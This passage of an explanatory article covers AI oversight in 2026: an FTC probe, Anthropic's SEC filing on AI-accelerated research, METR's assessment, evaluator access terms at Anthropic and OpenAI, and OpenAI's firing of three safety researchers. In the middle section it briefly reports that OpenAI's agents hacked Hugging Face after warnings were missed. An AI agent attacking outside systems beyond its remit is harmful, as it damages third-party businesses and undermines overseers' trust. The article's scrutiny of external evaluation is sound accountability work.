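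Anthropic publicly warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The warning does not show whether the company objected to any of the demands. The FTC generally keeps material from its investigations confidential, so the public may learn what the companies handed over only if the agency brings a case or the companies disclose it.

Subpoenas are also a limited source of safety information. The FTC has to know enough to ask the right questions, and by the time its investigation began, both companies had published their accounts or were about to. The agency also looks for harm to consumers, but the clearest victims of the summer's incidents were other businesses.

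### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to disclose risks. A company going public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue if it contains a material misstatement. Information is material if it matters to an investor, which can include technical developments that have harmed nobody and would never count as safety incidents.

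In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

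Five days earlier, METR had made a stronger claim about current progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

The two statements are compatible. METR measured progress on tasks with clear instructions and goals, which may be faster than progress in the research as a whole. Anthropic could accept METR's estimate and still deny that its current models alone had crossed the threshold. But the filing's wording lets the company acknowledge the threshold without conceding that it had crossed it earlier.

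METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and judged that it understated the acceleration. Some of the difference may come from timing, since METR's own assessment covered October.

### What outside evaluators may examine and publish

METR could make that criticism because Anthropic had given it internal data. Evaluators like METR can check a company's claims against evidence that regulators may never have requested. But the company controls their access, and the terms of that access determine how much the public learns.

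OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident shows how narrow those terms can be. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page report on 26 August. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7–13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings of late May and the week in which OpenAI traced the attack to itself.

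The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for several missed warnings, but no outsider had the job of checking whether it left any out.

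Both companies announced broader arrangements that autumn, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six METR staff with access similar to employees' | It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
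| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | They have more limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in mid-November | Each works within an agreed scope | It can redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The comparison is slightly generous because METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal authority and cannot stop the company from ending the examination. Its access seems broader than the agreed scopes at OpenAI, though, and a ban on vetoes prevents Anthropic from suppressing an unwelcome conclusion.

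Redactions can weaken a report even when the company cannot block it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and might increase the danger METR was describing. But the redactions also leave readers little means of checking METR's conclusion.

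OpenAI's terms let it affect a report by having confidential information redacted or by requesting a delay. Most of the company's research is secret, so "confidential information" is a broad category. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model about to go on sale. The evaluator can refuse a delay, but may be reluctant to if it depends on OpenAI for future access. Under either arrangement, government officials could see the unredacted evidence only if the company showed it to them or they had the power to demand it.

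### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the first to know that a company's public account is incomplete, and evaluators depend on them to explain what the records mean. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

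The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

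Both accounts could be partly true. A company can invite an evaluator in and still punish an employee for giving the evaluator information outside the agreed channels, particularly if the information concerns security weaknesses or customers. An employee who believes those channels leave out something important may see no other way to inform the evaluator. An outsider would need the policies, the messages and any instructions the researchers had received about METR to judge the case.

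California's whistleblower protection may not help much in a case like this, because it covers reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority. METR is a private organisation, so a conversation with it would not be protected.

About five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. This gave OpenAI's remaining safety staff an official way to speak with METR about matters within the agreed scope, but employees who want to raise something outside that scope face the same uncertainty as before.
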